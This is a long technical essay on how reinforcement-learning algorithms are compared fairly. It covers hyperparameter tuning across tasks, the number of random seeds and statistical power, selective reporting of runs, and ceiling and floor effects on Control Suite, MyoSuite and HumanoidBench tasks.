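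Researchers also have to decide whether to tune each algorithm once or separately for each task. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) ran a separate search for each pairing of eight algorithms with five tasks, 40 in total, and published the search ranges and the three best configurations from each search with its code. Tuning per task shows what each algorithm can do when carefully tuned for a known task, but not how well one configuration would work across tasks.

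### One configuration for every task

*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a comparison that rewards algorithms for working without separate tuning for each environment.

1. Run every configuration on every task with a few seeds, such as three.
2. Convert each score to the share of all observed results on that task that it beats.
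3. Choose the configuration with the highest average over the tasks.
4. Run that configuration on every task with many new seeds, and report those results.

The first step can use few seeds because the choice depends on an average over all the tasks, which cancels some of the noise. The researchers ran every configuration of four algorithms 250 times on six small tasks, then drew small samples from these runs to simulate 10,000 papers. With three seeds and separate tuning for each task, the ranking of the algorithms was wrong in 47 per cent of the simulated papers on the acrobot and 54 per cent on a grid world with a cliff. With 30 seeds, the error rates were still 22 and 14 per cent. When three seeds were used to choose a single configuration for all the tasks, the overall ranking was right in all 10,000 papers.

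These figures aren't fully comparable, since algorithms are easier to rank by their average over six tasks than on a single task. Even with the new method, the rankings on individual tasks were less consistent. But researchers often draw conclusions from an average, and the method made that conclusion reliable with less computation. One experiment took 1,762 hours of processor time, compared with 2,208 for separate tuning with ten seeds.

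The method also takes a manageable amount of compute on the Control Suite. Patterson and colleagues used it on all 28 benchmark tasks to test whether DDPG explores better when its noise is correlated over time. The search covered 36 configurations with three runs per task, or 3,024 runs, and finally testing a chosen configuration took 840 runs. They found no meaningful difference between the two kinds of noise. Correlated noise did better on only 10 of the tasks, and by a large margin only on "walker, run".

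Testing an algorithm with a single configuration can misrepresent how well it works for people who would tune it. In the test on small tasks, one version of DQN looked reliable when tuned separately for each task, but its best single configuration did worse than random actions on two of the six tasks. This matters to someone who wants an algorithm that works on a new task straight away, but less to an engineer who has one robot and time to search for a good configuration. Adkins and colleagues warn that someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive to its configuration by adding easy tasks on which every configuration does well, although rescaling the scores limits this.

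### Separate tuning tasks and shared code

Another remedy is to tune on some tasks and test on others, which saves computation and prevents researchers from fitting the settings to the test. RL Unplugged, a benchmark for learning from stored data, separates its tasks in this way, and Atari researchers have long had the option of tuning on five games and testing on all 57. But settings chosen on a few tasks may not suit the rest. When Patterson and colleagues tuned on two randomly chosen tasks out of six, the ranking of the algorithms varied widely depending on which two were chosen, even with 100 runs of every configuration.

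In the Control Suite, the split between tuning and test tasks would also have to keep all tasks that share a body in the same group. Tuning on "walker, walk" and testing on "walker, run" would provide little evidence of how the settings transfer to a new body. Testing on new bodies is stricter, but the three hard tasks in the DrQ-v2 scheme all use the humanoid, so researchers would have to either tune without any hard task or leave the hard tier out of the test.

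Tonic, a library of continuous-control algorithms, lets researchers train several algorithms with common code, so that a faster or more careful implementation isn't mistaken for a better algorithm. But the settings can still favour one algorithm. The JumpStart paper discusses an earlier project that reimplemented several algorithms for learning from stored data and tested them on the same versions of the datasets, without extensive tuning for each one. Behaviour cloning, which copies the actions in the data, often ranked near the bottom. After tuning, it ranked closer to the middle in continuous control.

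### Reporting the whole search

Researchers can also publish what they learned from the search instead of only the winner. With $m$ random configurations in order of score, from $x_1$ to the highest, $x_m$, the expected best score from $n$ random draws is

$$V(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{m}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{m}\right)^n\right]$$

if the same configuration may come up more than once. Plotting $V(n)$ against $n$ gives a budget curve, which shows how good an algorithm is likely to be after any amount of tuning up to the size of the search. If two curves cross, the better algorithm depends on how many configurations the user can afford to try.

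*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) plots the performance of several SAC variants against tuning budget. On seven continuous tasks, the variant SAC-λ-R performed best at every budget, so unequal tuning can't explain its lead. On the discrete tasks, a competitor named PQN gained the most from extra configurations, so a short search would have understated its performance.

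Budget curves and the sensitivity measure need no training runs beyond the search itself, but the search must cover the same broad range for every algorithm. If developers have already narrowed the range for their own method through months of informal trials, its curve starts high and the method looks easy to tune.

### Whether default settings are a fair choice

Some researchers would reply that most of this is unnecessary, because people run algorithms with their default settings. Someone who installs Acme's D4PG and has no time to tune it wants to know how it performs with those settings. A comparison at defaults is more informative for them than one after 50 tuning trials per algorithm, and an algorithm with good defaults deserves credit for them.

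This argument justifies a comparison in which every algorithm runs at its defaults on tasks that are equally new to all of them. But in a typical paper, the new algorithm's "defaults" are the settings that performed best on the test tasks, while the baseline's come from other tasks or another budget. Eimer and colleagues also found that software libraries' default settings typically don't transfer well to other environments. A user with a new task should therefore expect the new algorithm to lose some of its published lead, since its settings weren't chosen on that task.

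## How many random seeds a comparison needs

Training an algorithm again with the same settings but a different random seed gives a different return. Algorithm A may therefore outperform algorithm B by luck. With more training runs, a smaller lead is enough to make luck an unlikely explanation.

### Where the variation comes from

A training program uses random numbers to set the networks' initial weights, add exploration noise to the actions, pick stored transitions for each batch and place the body at the start of each episode. If the actors and the learner run in parallel, their relative speeds also vary from run to run. Small differences between runs can grow because each agent learns from the data it collects.

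Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, looked for the causes of variance between runs on five Control Suite tasks where it was unusually high. They trained DrQ-v2 from pixels for a million environment steps, with 40 seeds per task. On "walker, walk", most runs did well, but several learned nothing in the first 500 episodes, and most of those never recovered.

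Initial weights and initial experience explain little of the variation in returns between runs. Bjorck and colleagues started pairs of runs with the same weights and the same initial experience, let everything else vary, and found that the returns within a pair were almost uncorrelated. In the failed walker runs, the policy network's outputs had grown so large that the actions stuck at their limits. The gradient there is close to zero, so the policy could hardly change.

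They then combined three changes to the agent, two of which keep these outputs small. On "walker, walk", the standard deviation across runs fell from 350 points to 6, while the mean return rose from 769 to 964. How much runs vary therefore depends partly on the algorithm, and the number of seeds that is enough for one algorithm may be too few for another.

### What fixing a seed controls

Reusing a seed may not repeat a run exactly, because the seed doesn't control the timing of parallel processes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that settings for deterministic computation can slow training and may not cover every operation on a graphics processor. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studied sources of variation between runs one at a time instead of measuring only the combined effect of changing the seed. An exact repeat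 helps find bugs, but it provides no new evidence about how well the algorithm works.

Giving two algorithms the same seed doesn't ensure that they face the same random conditions. Patterson and colleagues describe a program that uses one random generator for everything. If one agent has a larger network, it draws more random numbers for its initial weights. The generator is then in a different state when the program chooses the starting position, so the two agents start in different places. Using separate generators for the agent and the environment avoids this.

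### Training runs and test episodes

A trained policy also gets different returns in different test episodes, for instance because the starting position changes. *Let's Play Again* (2019) studied this variability in individual trained agents on Atari games. Averaging over more test episodes gives a better estimate of how good one policy is, but gives no information about the policy that the next training run would produce.

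Let $\sigma_r$ be the standard deviation between the policies from different runs, and $\sigma_e$ the standard deviation between test episodes of one policy. With $n$ runs and $m$ test episodes for each, the mean has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between this mean and the one that unlimited runs would give. Suppose $\sigma_r$ is 150 points and $\sigma_e$ is 100. Testing one run for 100 episodes gives a standard error of about 150. Ten runs with ten episodes each also use 100 test episodes, but their standard error is about 48. More episodes per run reduce only the contribution from $\sigma_e$, which was already small.

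Bjorck and colleagues likewise found that noise from testing on a limited number of episodes was small compared with the variation between runs. The small standard errors for cart-pole swing-up in the 2018 suite paper measure only this noise, not how much retraining the agents would change the returns.

### Standard errors and power

From here on, each run has one score, its average over test episodes. If algorithm A's scores have a standard deviation of $s_A$ over $n_A$ runs, the standard error of its mean is

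$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar{x}_A) = \frac{s_A}{\sqrt{n_A}}$$

and the standard error of the difference between A and B is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B) = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}$$

Halving either one takes four times as many runs.

Researchers usually call a difference significant at the 5 per cent level if two equally good algorithms would produce one that large in at most 5 per cent of comparisons. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. If both algorithms have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, detecting a true gap of $\Delta$ with 80 per cent power takes about

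$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds per algorithm. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a standard deviation of 150 points and a true gap of 100, the answer is 36.

| Seeds per algorithm | Standard error of the difference | Chance of detecting a true gap of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 18% |
| 10 | 67 | 32% |
| 25 | 42 | 65% |
| 36 | 35 | 81% |

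A comparison with five seeds would miss this gap more than 80% of the time. Any significant lead it found for A would overstate the true gap, because the observed difference must exceed 1.96 × 95, or 186 points, to be significant.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same formula to post-training, which uses reinforcement learning to improve an already trained model. With a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between runs, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per configuration, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99.

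The formula treats the standard deviation as known, but researchers have to estimate it, often from a few pilot runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) show in *How Many Random Seeds?* that a pilot with five runs can easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40 per cent. In their example, researchers who made that error would plan for 7 seeds when they needed 17. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more seeds in the final comparison than the formula gives.

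Pairing the runs can reduce the number of seeds needed. If A and B share starting positions and other random choices, and this gives their scores a correlation of $\rho$, the required number is multiplied by $1-\rho$, so a correlation of 0.5 would cut 36 seeds to 18. Patterson and colleagues recommend pairing for this reason. The near-zero correlations in the DrQ-v2 experiment suggest that sharing initial weights and early experience would reduce the number very little on those tasks, although the pairs did not share later starting positions.

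Learning curves often show a separate confidence interval for each algorithm, and readers check whether the intervals overlap. Requiring no overlap is stricter than testing the difference directly. With ten seeds and a standard deviation of 150, each 95 per cent interval extends about 93 points either side of the mean, so the intervals separate only when the means differ by more than 186 points. A difference of about 131 points is significant in a direct test. Patterson and colleagues therefore suggest plotting an interval for the difference itself, which also shows how large the lead might be.

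### When some runs never learn

The normal approximation behind the formula works badly when runs fall into two groups. Suppose each run either learns the task and scores 950 or fails and scores 50, and one run in five fails. The mean is 770 and the standard deviation is 360, close to the original results on "walker, walk", but no run scores near 770. A researcher who trains five agents has a 33 per cent chance of seeing no failures. The sample mean is then 950, which is 180 points too high, but the estimated standard error is zero.

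Patterson and colleagues found that about 5 per cent of DQN runs did very badly on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task. At that rate, a sample of ten runs has about a 60 per cent chance of including no failures. In their example, several common kinds of confidence interval computed from ten runs did not contain the true mean. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed scores, and 30 were enough to estimate the mean well.

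Comparing how often algorithms fail takes even more runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares agents with and without memory in small grid worlds. Detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in their final success takes 11 seeds, but detecting the same difference in the share of runs that learn the task takes 93. The second measure needs more seeds because it reduces each run to a yes or no.

Plotting every run makes failures visible. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) recommends doing this when there are fewer than about ten runs. With more runs, a tolerance interval can show the range that covers, say, 90 per cent of agents. Unlike a confidence interval for the mean, it doesn't shrink to zero as the number of runs grows, so it remains useful to someone who plans to train only one agent.

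### False differences between identical algorithms

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, ten times on Gym's Half-Cheetah task, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016, which means a difference at least that large should be very rare between samples from the same algorithm.

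There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some splits will usually produce groups that look very different. The experiment therefore shows that five seeds can mislead but does not measure how often. Colas and colleagues estimated the frequency by taking 42 runs of one version of DDPG and repeatedly drawing two random groups from them. With five runs per group, a bootstrap test at the 5 per cent level gave a false positive about 10 per cent of the time. Welch's t-test, which divides the difference in means by its standard error and allows the two algorithms to have different variances, did so slightly more than 5 per cent of the time.

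In 2019, Colas and colleagues compared six statistical tests on simulated scores and on 192 runs each of SAC and TD3. They recommended Welch's test and advised against using the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs per algorithm. Rank-based tests, a common choice when scores aren't normally distributed, produced many false positives when one algorithm's scores were skewed and the other's were not. Welch's test had a false-positive rate of around 10 per cent in some skewed cases, so they suggested a stricter significance level, such as 1 per cent.

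The simulations also show that comparisons with few seeds often miss real differences. When the true gap was one standard deviation, Welch's test detected it 27 per cent of the time with 5 seeds, 55 per cent with 10 and 86 per cent with 20. When the gap was half that size, the test detected it only 69 per cent of the time with 50 seeds.

Patterson and colleagues instead prefer the bootstrap as the default test because it assumes little about the distribution of scores. They would use a t-test only after checking that the scores look suitable. But they consider three or five runs too few in the vast majority of cases, and used 30 or more in many of their own examples. With five or ten seeds, Welch's test is the safer choice, though it still can't account for a kind of failure that doesn't appear in the sample.

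A stricter significance level requires more seeds. At the 1 per cent level, the example with a gap of 100 points needs 53 seeds per algorithm, compared with 36 at the 5 per cent level. Testing many tasks separately also requires more seeds, because each extra test adds a chance of a false positive. If two equally good algorithms are compared on 24 independent tasks at the 5 per cent level, there is a 71 per cent chance of at least one significant difference. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which raises the requirement in the example to about 70 seeds per algorithm on each task. Pooling scores over tasks can avoid this increase if the claim is only about the suite as a whole.

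### Seeds in published comparisons

Few of the best-known comparisons come close to these numbers. Henderson and colleagues listed seven earlier papers on deep reinforcement learning, most of which reported five runs or fewer. The table lists later comparisons, including the 2026 experiments with the DR.Q algorithm. The last column gives the true gap that a comparison could detect with 80 per cent power if each algorithm's scores had a standard deviation of 150 points.

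| Work | Seeds | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tassa and colleagues, 2018 | 15 from features, 5 from pixels | 153 or 266 |
| Hoffman and colleagues, 2020 | 10 | 188 |
| Yarats and colleagues, 2021 | 10 | 188 |
| Bjorck and colleagues, 2021 | 40 on five tasks, 10 on sixteen others | 94 or 188 |
| Hoffman and colleagues, 2022 | 25 | 119 |
| *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, 2026 | 100, or 50 on "cheetah, run" | 59 or 84 |
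| DR.Q, 2026 | 10 | 188 |

Each detectable gap applies to a single task. On a stable task with a standard deviation of 20 points, ten seeds would be enough to detect a gap of about 25 points. Ten seeds are therefore reasonable for some tasks but far too few for others.

### Whether hard tasks need more seeds

Hard tasks take the most computing time to repeat. With DrQ-v2, 36 runs take about 104 hours on one easy task and around 3,100 hours on a humanoid task. The table shows the effect of such demands on seed counts, with Tassa and colleagues using a third as many seeds for pixels as for features. Bjorck and colleagues cut the number of seeds from 40 to 10 on their additional tasks to save computation, and left out the hard tier.

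The published results don't show a simple relationship between a task's difficulty and how much scores vary between seeds. The table gives the DrQ-v2 results with 40 seeds, and the number of seeds needed to detect a 100-point gap if the competing algorithm's scores varied as much.

| Task | Tier | Mean return | Standard deviation | Seeds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | Easy | 769 | 350 | 193 |
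| Finger, turn hard | Medium | 279 | 221 | 77 |
| Reacher, hard | Medium | 678 | 167 | 44 |
| Hopper, hop | Medium | 176 | 90 | 13 |
| Acrobot, swing-up | Medium | 122 | 76 | 10 |

The only easy task has the largest standard deviation. This may be partly because Bjorck and colleagues used the medium tier's default settings for every task, whereas Yarats and colleagues had made exceptions for the walker.

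The number of seeds needed also depends on the bounds on the return. If returns lie between 0 and 1,000 with a mean of $\mu$, their standard deviation can be at most $\sqrt{\mu(1000-\mu)}$. This is 500 when the mean is 500, but only 140 when the mean is 20. Scores hardly vary when every run fails on a hard task, and they vary most when some runs have learned the task and others have not. A hard task may therefore need few seeds when the data budget is too small for any algorithm to learn it, and many when a larger budget lets only some runs succeed.

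Variation also depends on the algorithm. When Henderson and colleagues ran several algorithms with five seeds each on Gym's Hopper task, the 95 per cent interval for mean return was 607 to 2,370 for DDPG and 2,854 to 3,076 for TRPO. The intervals for SimbaV2 and its competitors overlap on dog and humanoid tasks, but that group contains fewer tasks than the full benchmark, so its average is taken over fewer runs. The overlap is therefore not clear evidence that results on those tasks vary more.

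Researchers could do pilot runs, then use the remaining computation to run more seeds on the tasks whose scores vary most. They should fix the number of seeds for each task before comparing the algorithms. If they keep adding seeds until the difference becomes significant, they are more likely to mistake chance variation for a real difference.

### Dropping failed runs and reporting the best ones

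More seeds don't help if researchers choose which ones to report. In the example where one run in five fails, leaving out the failures raises the mean from 770 to 950. An algorithm that fails twice as often would also score 950, so the comparison would hide the difference in reliability.

Reporting only the best runs has a similar effect even when no run fails outright. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 150, the best five of ten runs average about 111 points above the true mean, and the best five of thirty average about 217 above. The selected runs also lie closer together, which makes the inflated result look more certain. Two of the seven papers on Henderson and colleagues' list reported only their top runs. One averaged the best five, and the other averaged the best two or three.

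Selecting runs can change a result, as Patterson and colleagues found when they tried to reproduce SAC's published curves on Half-Cheetah. They used 30 runs, while the original experiment had 5. Their mean return was lower at first, but matched the original once they added a phase of random exploration that was in the code but not in the paper. Their runs still varied more than the published ones, and choosing the best 5 of the 30 gave the closest match. This doesn't prove that SAC's developers selected their seeds, since five ordinary runs can happen to lie close together, but readers can't tell from the curves which happened.

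Some runs stop because the weights grow without limit or the simulator crashes. Patterson and colleagues advise against removing such runs or replacing them with new seeds, because the algorithm may have caused the crash. If it did, one option is to record the worst possible score, which is 0 in the Control Suite.

Reporting the best run can be justified when the user needs only one good policy and can train several agents to get it. The interaction budget must then include every run, so a fair competitor to the best of ten runs of one million steps each would get ten million steps in total.

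A configuration chosen because it produced the best run also needs to be tested on new seeds, just as it does after a hyperparameter search. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) builds this check into software that automatically searches for better controllers. The program first measures how much a baseline varies between seeds. When a single run sets a new record, the program retrains that configuration with other seeds and reports the mean of the new runs instead of the record. It accepts the configuration only if this mean beats the baseline by at least twice the measured noise and every new run meets the safety constraint.

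## Tasks that are too easy or too hard to separate algorithms

Running more seeds makes a small gap between algorithms easier to detect, but it doesn't help when a task is so easy or so hard that the algorithms all score about the same. This is called a ceiling effect when the scores are near the maximum and a floor effect when they are near the minimum. In both cases the algorithms may still differ in ways that the final return doesn't show.

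### Nominal and practical maxima

The nominal maximum in the Control Suite is 1,000, but what limits an algorithm is the practical maximum, the average return of the best possible policy. If a body takes $T$ steps to reach a position that earns the full reward, and earns $r_t$ at each step on the way, the return of the episode is at most

$$G \le (1000 - T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Each step that earns almost no reward on the way to the goal lowers the achievable score by nearly a point. Tassa and colleagues put the practical limit for the acrobot near 600 because the swing-up takes time. A score of 436 is therefore less than half of the nominal maximum but about 73 per cent of the practical limit.

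Lee and colleagues published scores for seven algorithms after one million steps on 21 Control Suite tasks, all those they used except the humanoid and dog tasks. The algorithms are SimbaV2, SimBa, BRO, TD-MPC2, the third version of Dreamer, TD7 (which extends TD3) and MR.Q (which learns features by predicting rewards and future states). The last column of the table covers only the five with the highest means over these tasks, which leaves out Dreamer and TD7.

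| Task | Lowest score | Highest score | Range among the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, easy | 966 | 983 | 0 |
| Ball-in-cup, catch | 968 | 984 | 2 |
| Cart-pole, balance | 996 | 999 | 3 |
| Quadruped, walk | 193 | 963 | 6 |
| Cart-pole, swing-up | 736 | 880 | 14 |
| Finger, spin | 335 | 988 | 139 |
| Acrobot, swing-up | 58 | 584 | 153 |
| Hopper, hop | 87 | 425 | 174 |

On 8 of the 21 tasks, the best five algorithms score within 20 points of each other. The acrobot is in the same group of easier tasks, but its scores range from 58 to 584. A ceiling effect also depends on which algorithms are compared. On "Quadruped, walk", the best five are too close to separate, but all score far above Dreamer's 193.

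When two algorithms both score near the maximum, the difference between them can be statistically significant but too small to matter. On ball-in-cup, Dreamer scored 968 and TD7 scored 984, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals don't overlap, because runs vary very little when all of them succeed. Dreamer's ball spent about 16 more steps of each episode outside the cup, and few users would choose an algorithm for that difference.

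### Why "solved" has no fixed meaning

Finding a task's practical maximum requires the optimal policy, which is unknown for most of these bodies. The suite includes an exact solver for the chain of sliding masses, but that domain isn't in the benchmark. There are also no human scores for reference because people can't solve continuous control tasks by hand, as Tassa and colleagues point out. The highest published score is only a lower bound on the practical maximum.

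An apparent ceiling is more believable when unrelated algorithms level off at the same score. On cart-pole swing-up, A3C scored 881 after a day of training in 2018. In 2025 SimbaV2 scored 880, and none of the variants that Lee and colleagues tested scored above 882. The practical maximum is therefore probably close to 882, with the other 118 of the 1,000 points lost while the pole is swinging upright. Scores on "Hopper, hop" don't agree in this way. The best score in the 2025 comparison was 425, but D4PG had reached 613 after a day of training in 2018. Taking 425 as the limit would therefore underestimate it by at least 188 points.

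Researchers use "solved" in different ways. For the 2018 suite, it meant that an agent was judged to perform the task as intended. HumanoidBench defines a success score for each task, but an agent can exceed it. SimbaV2 scored 845 on the walking task, where the success score is 700.

Researchers can use the word "solve" generously. In *V-Simba*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted the SimBa network to pixels and tested it on three tasks from Adroit, a suite in which a robot hand opens a door, hammers a nail or turns a pen. They write that the network "reliably solves or nearly solves all tasks", but the average success rate in their ablation table is 72.5 per cent, so readers need the success rate to judge whether Adroit still has room for improvement.

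### How the data budget creates floors and ceilings

When algorithms barely learn a set of tasks, their ranking on those tasks can mean very little. In the tables that Lee and colleagues compiled, PPO and Dreamer learned from features for one million steps. Both scored 0 on "humanoid, run", 5 on "humanoid, stand" and 1 on "humanoid, walk". Over all seven dog and humanoid tasks, PPO averaged 33 points and Dreamer 9, so PPO looks nearly four times as good. Most of that lead comes from "dog, stand", where PPO scored 129, Dreamer 22 and SimbaV2 981. On the 21 easier tasks, where both algorithms had learned something, Dreamer led with an average of 714 to PPO's 327.

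A task's effective floor is the score an agent gets without learning anything, and it isn't always zero. Researchers can measure it in a few episodes. On HumanoidBench's crawling task, an agent that acts at random scores 273, and Dreamer averaged 248 after a million steps. Without the random score, 248 could be mistaken for partial success.

A training budget can be too short for any algorithm to learn a task. In *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained DR.Q, their extension of MR.Q, from pixels for one million environment steps. Neither DR.Q nor any of its competitors achieved a meaningful score on "humanoid, run". The researchers note that DrQ-v2 needs 15 million steps to make progress on this task.

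When an algorithm scores near zero, the cause could be the budget or the algorithm itself. D4PG scored 1.4 on the same task from pixels in 2018, after 100 million steps, so even a larger budget than DrQ-v2's wasn't enough for it. DR.Q might learn the task in 15 million steps. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a million steps may be too few for its networks to learn good features from images, but only a longer run could test this.

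Kim and colleagues used 11 of the 12 tasks in DrQ-v2's medium tier, leaving out the robot arm. Their hard tier had the three humanoid tasks and four dog tasks. They kept most of DrQ-v2's difficulty labels but trained on every task for one million steps, without the longer budgets that had made the hard tasks learnable.

When algorithms score near a task's maximum, the budget is too long to show differences in learning speed. On ball-in-cup, DDPG scored 984.5 after 100 million steps in 2018, and TD7 scored 984 after one million in the 2025 comparison, but these scores don't show how early either algorithm learned to catch the ball.

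A shorter budget can separate algorithms that end with the same score. Suppose that algorithm A's return rises linearly from 0 to 980 in 50,000 steps, and algorithm B's does so in 200,000. Both score 980 after a million steps, but after 100,000 steps A scores 980 and B scores 490. Averaging each learning curve over the full million steps also separates them, at 956 against 882, but the gap is smaller because both curves stay at 980 for the last 800,000 steps.

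The shorter test measures how quickly the algorithms learn. It doesn't show which one ends up with the better policy, and the difference in speed may not matter. In this example, A saves about two hours on a robot that needs 50 milliseconds per step, but the saving could be seconds in a fast simulator.

### Dropping the easy tasks

In 2021, Yarats and colleagues asked researchers to stop evaluating on the easy tier. They considered its tasks mostly solved and wrote that these "may no longer provide any valuable signal in comparing different methods". Kim and colleagues followed this advice, citing the tasks' low difficulty. Excluding easy tasks is less common in experiments where agents learn from features. Lee and colleagues kept the easier tasks in 2025, and Lyu and colleagues used 21 of them in 2026 alongside seven dog and humanoid tasks.

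Dropping the easy tasks is most justified when every algorithm gets the same budget. Kim and colleagues report 4.8 hours per million steps on one graphics card, so running five seeds for a million steps on each of the nine easy tasks would have taken 216 hours. Much of that time would have gone to tasks that all the algorithms can solve, such as balancing a pole.

But the 2021 labels are not a very good guide to which tasks lack headroom, at least for agents that learn from features. Of the eight tasks on which the best five algorithms scored within 20 points of each other, five are in DrQ-v2's easy tier and three are in its medium tier. On the other four easy tasks, the highest and lowest scores among those algorithms differed by 23 to 148 points. Scores from recent algorithms, with the same observations and budget, are a better basis for removing a task than its old label.

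#### What easy tasks still catch

An easy task can reveal a fault that does not appear on hard tasks. SimbaV2 divides its rewards by a running estimate of how much returns vary, and a bound keeps the scaled returns within the range that its critic can represent. Lee and colleagues tested SimbaV2 without this bound, using three seeds per task.

| Tasks | With the bound | Without the bound |
|---|---|---|
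| Cart-pole, balance | 999 | 694 |
| Cart-pole, swing-up | 880 | 758 |
| Mean of seven dog and humanoid tasks | 729 | 733 |

The agent failed because the task was easy. When it balances the pole every time, its returns are high and hardly vary, so the divisor becomes small, the scaled returns move outside the critic's range, and learning breaks down. If only the hard tasks had been tested, the bound would have seemed unnecessary. Removing input normalisation also had a larger effect on the easier tasks, where the mean fell from 874 to 779, than on the hard ones, where it fell from 729 to 700.

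Easy tasks also reveal unreliable training. On the sparse version of cart-pole balance, BRO averaged 852 over five seeds, with a 95 per cent interval of ±289 points, while the other six algorithms scored at least 967. No run can score above 1,000, so these figures imply that four BRO runs were nearly perfect and one scored about 260. One failure in five runs is too little evidence to estimate how often BRO fails, but it is worth investigating because the task's difficulty is unlikely to be the cause.

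These checks don't need the full budget if the algorithms learn the task early. Running V-Simba on the nine easy tasks with five seeds would take about 22 hours at 100,000 steps per run. A short check would miss faults that appear only after long training, so a few full-length runs would still be useful.

#### Whether dropping them favours the new method

If older algorithms score 980 out of 1000 on a task, a new one can score at most 20 points higher but could score hundreds lower. An informative result on that task would therefore almost always count against the new algorithm. Leaving the task out removes a chance to find a weakness and hardly reduces the new algorithm's chance to show an advantage.

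Without the easier Control Suite tasks, SimbaV2 would have had the highest mean in every group of tasks at low update-to-data ratios. On those easier tasks, TD-MPC2 averaged 889 and SimbaV2 874. About half of TD-MPC2's lead came from the acrobot task, where scores are far from saturated, so dropping the whole group would also have removed a task that separates the algorithms well. Lyu and colleagues likewise found that DR.Q does poorly on Gym's Hopper, which has one leg and only three motors, and they suggest that using the same hyperparameters on every benchmark may be the cause.

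Dropping tasks biases a comparison less if someone else chose which tasks to drop. Kim and colleagues used a division of tasks that other researchers had published five years earlier, so they can't have designed it to favor V-Simba. The risk of bias is greater when researchers run every task, see the scores and then decide which tasks are "too easy" to report. Publishing the omitted scores in an appendix would let readers check for this bias.

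### How much room the hard tasks still have

The humanoid and dog tasks are no longer uniformly hard for agents that learn from features. The table gives the highest mean among the 12 algorithms that Lee and colleagues compared at one million steps, and SimbaV2's best mean when they varied its update ratio from one to eight. The last column gives D4PG's scores after a day of training on the 2018 benchmark, which did not include the dog tasks. These scores show that a higher return is possible with more experience.

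| Task | Best of 12 algorithms | SimbaV2 at its best update ratio | D4PG after a day, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, stand | 981 | 981 | – |
| Dog, walk | 935 | 949 | – |
| Dog, trot | 877 | 898 | – |
| Dog, run | 569 | 655 | – |
| Humanoid, stand | 920 | 933 | 959 |
| Humanoid, walk | 754 | 819 | 960 |
| Humanoid, run | 204 | 272 | 643 |

The standing tasks and "dog, walk" have little room left for improvement. "Humanoid, run" has the most: SimbaV2's best result at one million steps is at least 371 points below a return that D4PG had already reached with a much larger budget. The room for improvement is shrinking on "dog, run", where DR.Q is the first algorithm to average more than 700 within a million steps, according to Lyu and colleagues.

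They also report that DR.Q scored 15.5 per cent higher than SimbaV2 over the seven "hard" tasks. SimbaV2's mean was 729, so DR.Q's would be about 842, which is not far below the 874 that SimbaV2 averaged on the 21 easier tasks. Comparisons on the hard group increasingly depend on the two running tasks and "humanoid, walk".

The ceiling also helps explain why extra updates hardly raised SimbaV2's scores on the easier tasks. With eight updates per step instead of one, its score on "humanoid, walk" rose from 568 to 819, while its score on ball-in-cup, already near the ceiling, rose only from 981 to 982.

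The same seven tasks are still hard when agents learn from pixels. Kim and colleagues found that V-Simba was competitive with MR.Q on them, but full success "remains elusive" within a million steps. They think that closing the gap with agents that learn from features will take better algorithms as well as better networks. For now, the pixel version of the hard tier leaves plenty of room for improvement, although scores on "humanoid, run" are too close to the minimum to tell which algorithm is making progress.

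### Suites that papers add for headroom

Papers from 2025 and 2026 add tasks from other suites, partly because scores on much of the Control Suite are close to the maximum. The added suites can also contain tasks that are too easy or too hard to separate algorithms. MyoSuite simulates a human hand driven by 39 muscle controls, and Lee and colleagues used five of its tasks in two versions, one with a fixed goal and a harder one with a random goal. SimbaV2 succeeded every time on all five fixed-goal tasks. On the random-goal version of the posing task, every algorithm had a success rate of zero, including SimbaV2 with eight updates per step.

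SimbaV2 has a success rate of 0 or 100 per cent on six of the ten MyoSuite tasks, and at least 93 per cent on three others. Only the remaining task, turning a key to a random goal, has a success rate far from both limits, at 62 per cent. SimBa succeeds 7 per cent of the time on that task, and this 55-point gap accounts for more than half of SimbaV2's lead over SimBa on the suite. Success rates also hide differences between agents on the hardest tasks, because an agent that nearly reaches the target pose scores the same as one that doesn't move.

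HumanoidBench leaves more room for algorithms to improve. SimbaV2 exceeded the success score on 5 of the 14 tasks that Lee and colleagues used. On four others, including the hurdles and the maze, its score was less than a third of the way from the random score to the success score. Lyu and colleagues added 14 more tasks in which the robot has jointed hands. For walking, the hands increase the number of controls from 19 to 61 and observed values from 51 to 151. Most of the added information is irrelevant to walking, so the task also tests whether an agent can learn to ignore it. On the tasks with hands, DR.Q scored 58.9 per cent higher than FoG, another recent algorithm.

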